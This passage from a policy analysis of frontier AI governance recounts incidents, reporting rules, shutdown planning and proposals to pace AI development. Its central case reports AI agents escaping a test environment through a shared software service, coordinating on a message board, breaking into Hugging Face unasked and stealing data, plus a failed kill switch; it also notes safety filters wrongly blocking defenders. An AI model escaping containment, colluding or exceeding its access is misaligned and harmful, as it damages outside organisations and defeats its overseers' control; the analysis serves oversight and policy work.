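There are also too few people to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the largest developers, accepts that outside assessments can support internal ones, but says that few assessors are capable and that their methods are immature. If ten developers each hosted four teams the size of Apollo's, this would require 240 evaluators, several times the staff of the EU's AI safety unit. Governments could start with the three or four most advanced developers and add others as more evaluators gain experience.

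OpenAI says a safety case for AI can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Bengio and colleagues would largely agree, but they would require a developer to wait until it could make a convincing case, while OpenAI's guidelines would let it continue training with documentation that falls short of one.

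## Preparing for incidents and emergencies

Evaluators will miss some problems and some safety cases will be wrong, so the expert statements also ask governments to prepare for failures. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury or the disruption of a power grid. A near miss could have led to harm but didn't. An emergency is an incident that is still unfolding or about to begin, so people have to act before they fully understand it.

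If an AI agent escapes its test environment but stays within the developer's network, that is a near miss. If it steals another company's data, that is an incident. If copies of it are running on machines that nobody can find, that is an emergency. A near miss can become an emergency within days, and the people on duty may not know which stage it has reached.

Most preparation has to be done before an emergency starts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that spread through its systems over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Parliaments can't pass laws that quickly, and an official who has never dealt with the developer's security staff will lose time finding out how to reach them. Stopping a model also costs its developer money, so it is easier to agree in advance on who may order it.

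### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. To measure the models' full ability, its engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent attacks. The test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal service that agents could install software from. The agents got online through flaws in that service, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to.

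The agents had also set up a message board where they left notes for one another. About 1,200 agents found it and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which cites a METR investigation. The timeline below combines Hugging Face's disclosure with OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|
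| Late May | Agents in training runs get online without permission | One OpenAI team sees some of it |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the hacking test, and they decide not to stop it | On-call staff, in part |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the software service; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and block the routes they used | Security staff, but their leaders do not realise the agents are communicating |
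| 7–8 July | Tests restart, and agents are online again the next day | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an unknown attacker and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, having told the police | The public, but nobody knows who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data is safe | Neither company |
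| 19–20 July | After another alarm, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The most harmful decision was to let the hacking test run on 27 June. Staff had already linked the alarm to the test and knew that agents were using the software service as a message board. A hacking test is bound to set off alarms, which may be why this alarm didn't worry them more. OpenAI accepts in its report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff acted firmly on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a compromised service and missed that agents were working together.

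When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. Other likely victims would benefit from arranging such access before an attack.

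The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also used other people's accounts on several services and broke into a customer's application running on Modal Labs' platform. Modal says they did not get into the platform itself.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account quickly, within a day of making the connection, but it also decided what outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. They therefore could not explain why nobody stopped the agents in May or on 27 June. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, not the airline, decides what to investigate.

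### Containment and the October letter

The 400 or so scientists who published the letter of 13 October were responding to this break-in and others like it. They warned that without immediate changes future incidents "will be far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure", according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Their letter contains four main requests:

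- Developers should at first keep any model capable of cyberattacks isolated from outside networks.
- Someone independent of the developer should oversee this.
- An international body should set containment standards for the whole industry.
- Developers should report every containment failure to that body, which would eventually make the reports public.

For the short term, the scientists recommend strong isolation, including "airgapping", which means having no connection to the internet at all. OpenAI's test environment was still connected through its software service, and an air gap would have closed the route the agents took. But air gaps are inconvenient because engineers have to copy in all the software an agent might need and can't see how the agent behaves on the live web. Developers will eventually want to connect their models, so a containment standard would have to specify what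 they must show before they do.

OpenAI's technical report draws a similar lesson and recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Suppose an environment has three barriers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, one attempt in a million gets through all three. If all three barriers rely on the same piece of software, a single flaw can open them together, and the figure is closer to one in 100. In July, the agents used the same software service as a message board and as their way out. A standard should therefore require someone to check whether barriers share a weakness.

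Even if each escape attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is about a 50% chance that at least one agent gets out when 700 agents each make 1,000 attempts.

Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board". Like the scientists' proposed body, it would handle incident reports, but it would also regulate the testing and release of models. A few days before the scientists' letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That is hard to accept because the act generally exempts testing before release, and the July break-in began during such testing.

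Yann LeCun argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk. OpenAI's report contains considerable evidence of engineering failures. The company's engineers had turned the safeguards off, many agents shared one set of credentials, and staff misjudged an alarm. In later tests, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

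The report also contains evidence that better engineering may not be enough. Engineers had blocked the known routes by 6 July, but within days the agents found a flaw that nobody knew about. If models find new flaws faster than people can fix them, such failures will continue even at careful companies.

The scientists' requests make sense even if LeCun is right that containment failures are engineering mistakes, because standards would help prevent those mistakes and a register would help find other systems with the same flaws. His view matters more for how strict the isolation should be and whether officials need emergency powers. The register could also help settle the argument. If he is right, containment failures should become rarer as developers adopt the standards. If they become more common among developers that follow the standards, engineering mistakes will be a less convincing explanation.

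### One invented incident, three deadlines

A hypothetical Californian developer has revenue above $500 million, sells a frontier model worldwide and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its engineers also use the model as an agent to maintain software. At 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, they discover that the agent broke into a Belgian hospital's network on Saturday. The hospital's computers failed for several hours, and a patient was seriously injured. The engineers have stopped the agent.

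| Rules | Whom the developer must tell | Time allowed | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 am | The office's annual report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cyberattack, 15 for serious harm to health | Saturday 6 March | Nothing automatically |
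| California's SB 53 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | The state's annual report |

The deadlines get shorter as the harm gets worse. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have ten days to report a death and two to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, if the agent were still running and might kill someone, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 15-day rule is in the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

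EU cybersecurity law separately requires the hospital to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. If it noticed the attack on Saturday, it would have to warn Belgian officials by Sunday, 16 days before California's deadline.

The public would learn little from any of these reports. In California, nobody can obtain them through a public records request, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will share them with the governor and legislators, possibly after removing anything the company calls a trade secret. The state's annual reports begin in 2027.

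If a break-in led only to stolen data and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it in California or New York. California's law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and also a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's amended law largely follows California's. The EU's five-day deadline would still apply, though it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover a model that the developer never released.

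With both changes, the invented case closely resembles the July break-in. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. This is disputable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to make it hack. But a developer is unlikely to interpret its reporting duty more strictly than the state does.

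The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to cover models still in training or testing. OpenAI wanted the law to apply when a model could get past another company's security and compromise confidential information. That would have covered the break-in, but probably not the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, when staff had seen agents attacking only OpenAI's own systems.

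Those warnings are why reporting rules should cover near misses. A 72-hour deadline that started on 27 June would have run out on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If the deadline had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, even the fastest report would have come after the damage. Lawmakers should therefore focus more on what starts a deadline than on how long it is.

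### Why people report or stay silent

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

American officials then set up a confidential reporting system for near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes because reporting is safer than keeping quiet. NASA doesn't punish anyone and removes names before it shares a report. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which people must report separately.

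Cybersecurity has a worse record, because a company that admits to a breach can expect angry customers and lawsuits. Even a legal duty to report isn't enough when a company thinks it can keep the breach secret. In 2016, hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft secret for a year, although many American states, including California, required companies to disclose such breaches. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up the theft.

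AI developers have disclosed some incidents and allegedly withheld others. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta then reported an attack on one company and Google attacks on three. OpenAI's disclosure had led other developers to look for problems they might otherwise have missed. But California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

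An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This objection is self-serving, but it points to a real incentive problem. A company that says nothing about incidents may avoid a lawsuit, and outsiders can't tell whether its silence means it had none.

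Governments could follow aviation in treating near misses differently from serious incidents. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and could still face penalties for causing them. They could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to fine them, and would face a heavy penalty only for concealing one. Removing names won't protect developers as well as it protects pilots, though, because there are so few frontier developers that readers will often guess which one was involved.

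The scientists want every containment failure to become public eventually. Publication could wait until the developer has fixed the flaw, which would keep the details from attackers until then. In California, developers and members of the public can already report incidents confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident reports among the decisions that California must get right early on. Someone has to read each report, and a rule covering every near miss would produce far more of them.

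### Emergency plans and shutdown orders

In Venice in 2024, scientists proposed emergency agreements that would commit national authorities to measures including tripwires and contingency plans. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the matter was urgent because the scientists thought that dangerous systems were likely within decades but could appear at any time. A contingency plan that works at any hour needs at least a trigger, a contact point, someone with authority to order a shutdown, and rehearsals.

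A tripwire sets the response in advance, so the people on duty don't have to decide whether something is serious enough to act on. For example, if an agent gets unapproved internet access, all related tests could stop until someone senior restarts them. OpenAI could have applied that rule in late May. False alarms will waste some computing time, but that is a small loss compared with a break-in at another company.

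On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discussed the attack without knowing they were investigating the same agents. They found out three days later by comparing stolen credentials and other traces. A shared alert service could have made that comparison sooner. November's Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which France published as the Paris Call, calls rapid alert systems "essential" (in the Dutch government's copy) and proposes building them on existing cybersecurity arrangements. That is sensible, but the signatories did not settle who would run the systems, what would trigger an alert or how quickly it must go out. The United States and China have separately announced a channel for AI incidents.

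**Authority.** The Paris Declaration is more specific about shutdown than the Venice proposal, because developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms. But developers still decide whether to use them, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. California state agencies have recommended going further. Their recommendations, which are not yet law, appear in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 and asked for these recommendations after the break-ins.

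An immediate shutdown may also take longer than officials expect. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later the company ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since found. The process took nine days, even though the company wanted the shutdown and controlled every copy. Officials can't check that a developer has obeyed a shutdown order without a list of the copies and where they run, so the registration that the Venice scientists proposed is also part of emergency planning.

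Shutting down a model that customers use is harder still, because a hospital or a bank may depend on it. An official who can only switch everything off will hesitate, perhaps for too long. The law should also allow smaller steps, such as cutting a model's internet access or stopping new sessions. The shutdown system needs strong protection, since a hacker who got into it could cut off every customer at once.

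**Rehearsal.** The Paris Declaration does not commit anyone to practise any of this. American nuclear plants must rehearse their emergency plans with local authorities every two years. An AI regulator could name a model without warning on a Sunday and time how long the developer takes to find and stop every copy. Weekends are a good time for such a drill. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

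## Slowing or halting development

A shutdown order deals with one dangerous model. In many of the statements, experts also ask governments to slow or stop the development of new models at every company. They make four different requests, all of which people tend to call a "pause".

### A pause, a ban, a limit and a brake

| Request | Trigger | Scope | Duration | What ends it | What is undefined |
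|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause (*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 2023) | None; immediate | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The calendar | How to measure "more powerful", and what happens in month seven |
| Ban until conditions are met (*Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025) | None; immediate | Developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Who judges the two conditions, and which research counts |
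| Ban until conditions are met (moratorium call, September 2026) | None; immediate | Development, financing and sale of frontier AI | Open-ended | Five conditions, including independent certification | How reliable human control must be |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement (September 2026) | A common threshold | AI systems' work on more capable AI, including inside companies | Open-ended | Developers can do it safely | Where the threshold lies and how to measure it |
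| Means to slow down later (*Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026) | A future decision | "Automated AI development" at the frontier | Not stated | Not stated | Who decides, and on what evidence |

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that will then do most of the research on its successor. Under the 2023 letter, the developer would wait six months and then start training, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. Under the superintelligence statement, it could argue that its model is not superintelligent and continue. The moratorium would stop both the training and the sale of the developer's existing frontier models. A limit on self-improvement would probably let the developer train and sell the model, but not use it to do the research. If governments did everything *Pacing the Frontier* calls for, the developer could proceed while officials built the tools to slow development later.

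A fixed pause is the easiest of these to understand and obey. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers would have learned little from studying the models of the time, which could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He believes an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. His point is fair for laboratory research, but governments could have used six months in 2023 to hire testers and write reporting rules, both of which would have been useful when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

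Neither ban would expire before the problem was solved. Their weakness is that whoever judges whether the conditions have been met controls how long the ban lasts. The superintelligence statement does not specify how many scientists could dissent before there was no longer a "broad scientific consensus". Experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that a strict judge might never lift the ban.

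In June, about eight weeks before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, Anthropic similarly called on the major developers to consider a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, Dawn reported. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few days earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Sceptics saw the warning as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

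### Why no company slows down alone

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose developers A and B share a market worth $10 billion a quarter. If they move at the same speed, each gets $5 billion. If only one races, it gets $9 billion and the other gets $1 billion. Racing also causes accidents, so each company's expected losses rise by $3 billion a quarter for every developer that races.

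| Result in $ billion a quarter | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Developer A is $1 billion better off racing than slowing, whatever developer B does. The same is true for B, so both race and lose $1 billion a quarter, although each would have made $5 billion if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in July for the developers' position.

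In this example, a penalty makes racing the worse choice for a developer if its expected cost exceeds the $1 billion the developer gains from it. A fine of slightly more than $1 billion a quarter is enough if inspectors catch every breach, but it has to exceed $10 billion if they catch one in ten. California's current maximum of $1 million per violation would make no difference, even if the state caught every breach.

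Verification can deter cheating even without a fine, provided each side threatens to race again if the other cheats. Suppose A and B agree to slow for two years. If A cheats from the start, it gains $1 billion in every quarter before B finds out and loses $6 billion in every quarter afterwards. Cheating is profitable only if A can hide it for at least seven of the eight quarters. Cheating becomes more tempting towards the end, when A has less to lose, which is a disadvantage of any pause with a fixed end date.

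The threat of a rival's response will not deter a developer from breaking an agreement on self-improvement if a short burst of racing could win it the whole market for good. A developer with automated research might build such a lead in a few months, too quickly for its rival to respond in time. The agreement therefore needs inspectors who notice a breach within weeks, perhaps by monitoring the chips developers use.

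Legal liability could also change the payoffs. If courts made each developer bear $5 billion in expected losses from its own racing instead of $3 billion, each would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, favours product liability over a system of official approval. Liability would still work badly for the largest catastrophes.

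Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said in response to the staff letter that the companies "could just stop", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The companies have done so, but only for weeks at a time. A longer joint slowdown raises a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote in September that, for this reason, some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned antitrust in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

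### Why automated research is the feared trigger

The number of people available to design experiments, write code and judge results normally limits how fast AI develops, but AI systems have started to take over this work. Michael Parekh, an investor who writes about technology, distinguishes three stages in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026): AI helps people do the research, AI does most of it under supervision, and AI builds its successor without human involvement. He puts the industry in the second stage. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without people but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

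The danger is that each model could shorten the time needed to build the next. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model, and every new model halves the time. The next three would take three months, six weeks and about three weeks. Chip shortages or harder problems would probably slow the pace eventually, but outside evaluators who need six weeks to assess a model would be falling behind by the fourth.

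Speed is more dangerous if the models have goals that nobody intended, because a flawed model might pass its flaws on to its successor. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand control of the research to a system that is not clearly aligned with what people want.

To set a threshold, governments need a way to measure how far automation has gone. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist. Anthropic had provided some rough indicators by then, including the figures for code in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and METR produced a better indicator in November.

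| Measure | Reported figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that AI writes | 80% | Doesn't show who decides what to build |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day | Eight times the figure two years earlier | More code may not mean more progress |
| Length of task that AI can finish alone | Doubling about every four months | Test tasks may be tidier than real research |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Depends on the choice of tests, and can rise for other reasons |

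METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate the last figure. They compared the models' scores on a combined index of tests since October 2025 with the trend over the previous 19 months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate.

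A regulator would struggle to enforce a limit using estimates like these. Anthropic would exceed a limit of 1.5 times the earlier rate on METR's main estimate, but not on the one that includes other developers. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but a regulator would then need confidential access to the same data.

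A more direct test would be to have some research teams work without the newest model for a month and compare their progress with that of similar teams who had it. This would help separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips or staff, although a month may be too short to judge research progress.

The uncertainty does not justify waiting for a perfect measure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation suggests fully automated self-improvement could be less than a year away. Extrapolating from about a year of data at one company is risky, but governments would need much of the coming year to pass a law.

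### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI's slowdown and pause in August 2026 are the best evidence of what a halt looks like in practice. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company slowed work on the model. On 18 August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks and cover some reinforcement learning.

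OpenAI explained the August measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face break-in as well as the evidence about Astra. It released Astra within weeks, so the measures were a short interruption rather than a change of direction.

The second pause followed another containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in a restricted training environment got limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This was much quicker than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of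 Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models and blocked them from using tools, but kept ChatGPT and its service for outside developers running. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, although that run had already penalised such behaviour, and planned a new one with more safeguards. Abandoning a run can cost far more than delaying it, because the developer loses the computing time already used.

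OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI says it can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Other companies kept training during the pause, although Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training after its own containment failures.

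The pauses show that a company can halt its riskiest work without cutting off its customers, but they are weak evidence that voluntary pauses are enough. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to restart without needing outside approval. Shortly before the second pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

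### Amodei's November plan

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, joint limits on the speed of development in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that companies should use the time to make their models safer. On 30 November he turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

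- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would host them, much as some banks host supervisors.
- **A speed limit.** After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.
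- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training is the most important change. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or deter the *deployment* of dangerous models. The November version would also cover a model that its developer never plans to release, such as one of the two behind the Hugging Face break-in.

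The waiting period has received more attention, but it may delay development less than it seems. Researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so 60-day waits across five generations of models would add less than the full 300 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions, but four months is well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped to gain. The wait is better understood as time to test each new model before it influences the next.

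Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum its chief executive recommends for everyone. During the wait, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. This exception is sensible but will be hard to enforce, because the same work can also speed up AI development. For example, using the model to find flaws in training software makes the software safer, but probably also makes the next training run faster.

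Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei describes the measures as experiments. Anthropic could reverse them, as it reversed its earlier promise to pause training.

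### The case against slowing, and the replies

The most serious drawback of slowing development is that people would wait longer for any benefits from AI. Amodei, who opposes a general pause partly for this reason, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how the case for slowing down depends on the estimated risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and slowing down would delay that by the four months in Gould and Bostock's forecast. About 10 million more people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points. By this calculation, someone who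 thinks that chance is close to zero should reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% should accept a delay that removes just over 1% of that risk.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for slowing. It also leaves out smaller disasters and economic losses. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long halt could hurt many people's savings. A limit on new frontier models would at least let doctors and scientists keep using the existing ones.

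Rivals would also keep working during a pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Gould and Bostock are right, American companies could lose four months of that lead by adopting a 60-day wait alone. The risk of falling behind is a strong objection to a long halt by one country, but a weaker one to short delays that improve security. A lead disappears anyway if spies can copy a model's weights, and Anthropic gave securing its weights as one of the main reasons for its delay. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

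A halt could lead to a dangerous jump in the size of training runs, because companies might keep buying chips during it. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, its first training run after a one-year halt could be four times as large as its last. Evaluators would have had no intermediate models to learn from. The danger is greatest with a fixed pause, after which everyone can resume at once. A law could prevent this by ending the halt gradually, for instance by raising the limit on training runs in steps as each new model passes its tests.

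In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is likely to end badly, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed slowing down. He argues that a freeze would protect the leaders' position. Unlimited racing can concentrate power too, since the first company to automate its research might leave everyone else behind. Handing the decision to officials would not remove the problem, because a government that can halt research can use that power to favour friendly companies. He cites the American restrictions of June 2026, which came without published rules, as a warning. He therefore wants any pacing law to set its thresholds in advance, let companies appeal to a court, and expire unless legislators renew it.

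Sacks has made this complaint most bluntly. In September he told the companies that they should slow down and ask for nothing in return, and he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October he criticized a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

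He is right that a fixed threshold would eventually catch ordinary companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors less easily than Anthropic can. But his suggestion that companies slow down voluntarily runs into the problem shown in the payoff table, since each would lose business to any rival that didn't. The charge of regulatory capture is also a poor fit for the November plan, because testers with the power to block training would be a greater threat to Anthropic than to a start-up that trains no frontier models. Companies' lobbying is a better test of their sincerity than their essays. The New York legislator Alex Bores, for example, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

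### What governments have promised

None of the declarations or laws described so far commits a state to slowing development. The closest promises are the one companies made at Seoul, to stop if they could not contain a model's risks, and the one in the Paris Call, to build the means to pause a model's training. The governments that signed the Paris Call did not say when a developer would have to use those means. The EU's power to withdraw a model and the American restrictions of June apply to models on the market, not to the development of their successors.

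OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, also says that pacing would require government measures that "shift incentives", and promises detailed proposals soon.

A California bill comes closer to what the experts want. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. From 1 April 2027, it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Both rules would apply only to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The spending threshold would exempt small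 start-ups however cheap chips became, which addresses Sacks's complaint about the October bill.

A weakness of the limit on computing power is that it is set as a share of a company's total, so a company that doubled its total could also double what it used for research.

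## Agreeing and verifying rules between countries

California's proposed limits would not slow a developer in Beijing, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to restrict its own companies while it suspects the other of racing ahead. Experts therefore ask governments to agree on common rules and on ways to check that each country is following them.

### What an international body could do

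People who call for an international AI agency may have any of five jobs in mind for it. Each has a precedent in another field, though none of the precedents fits well.

| Job | What it would mean for AI | Precedent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
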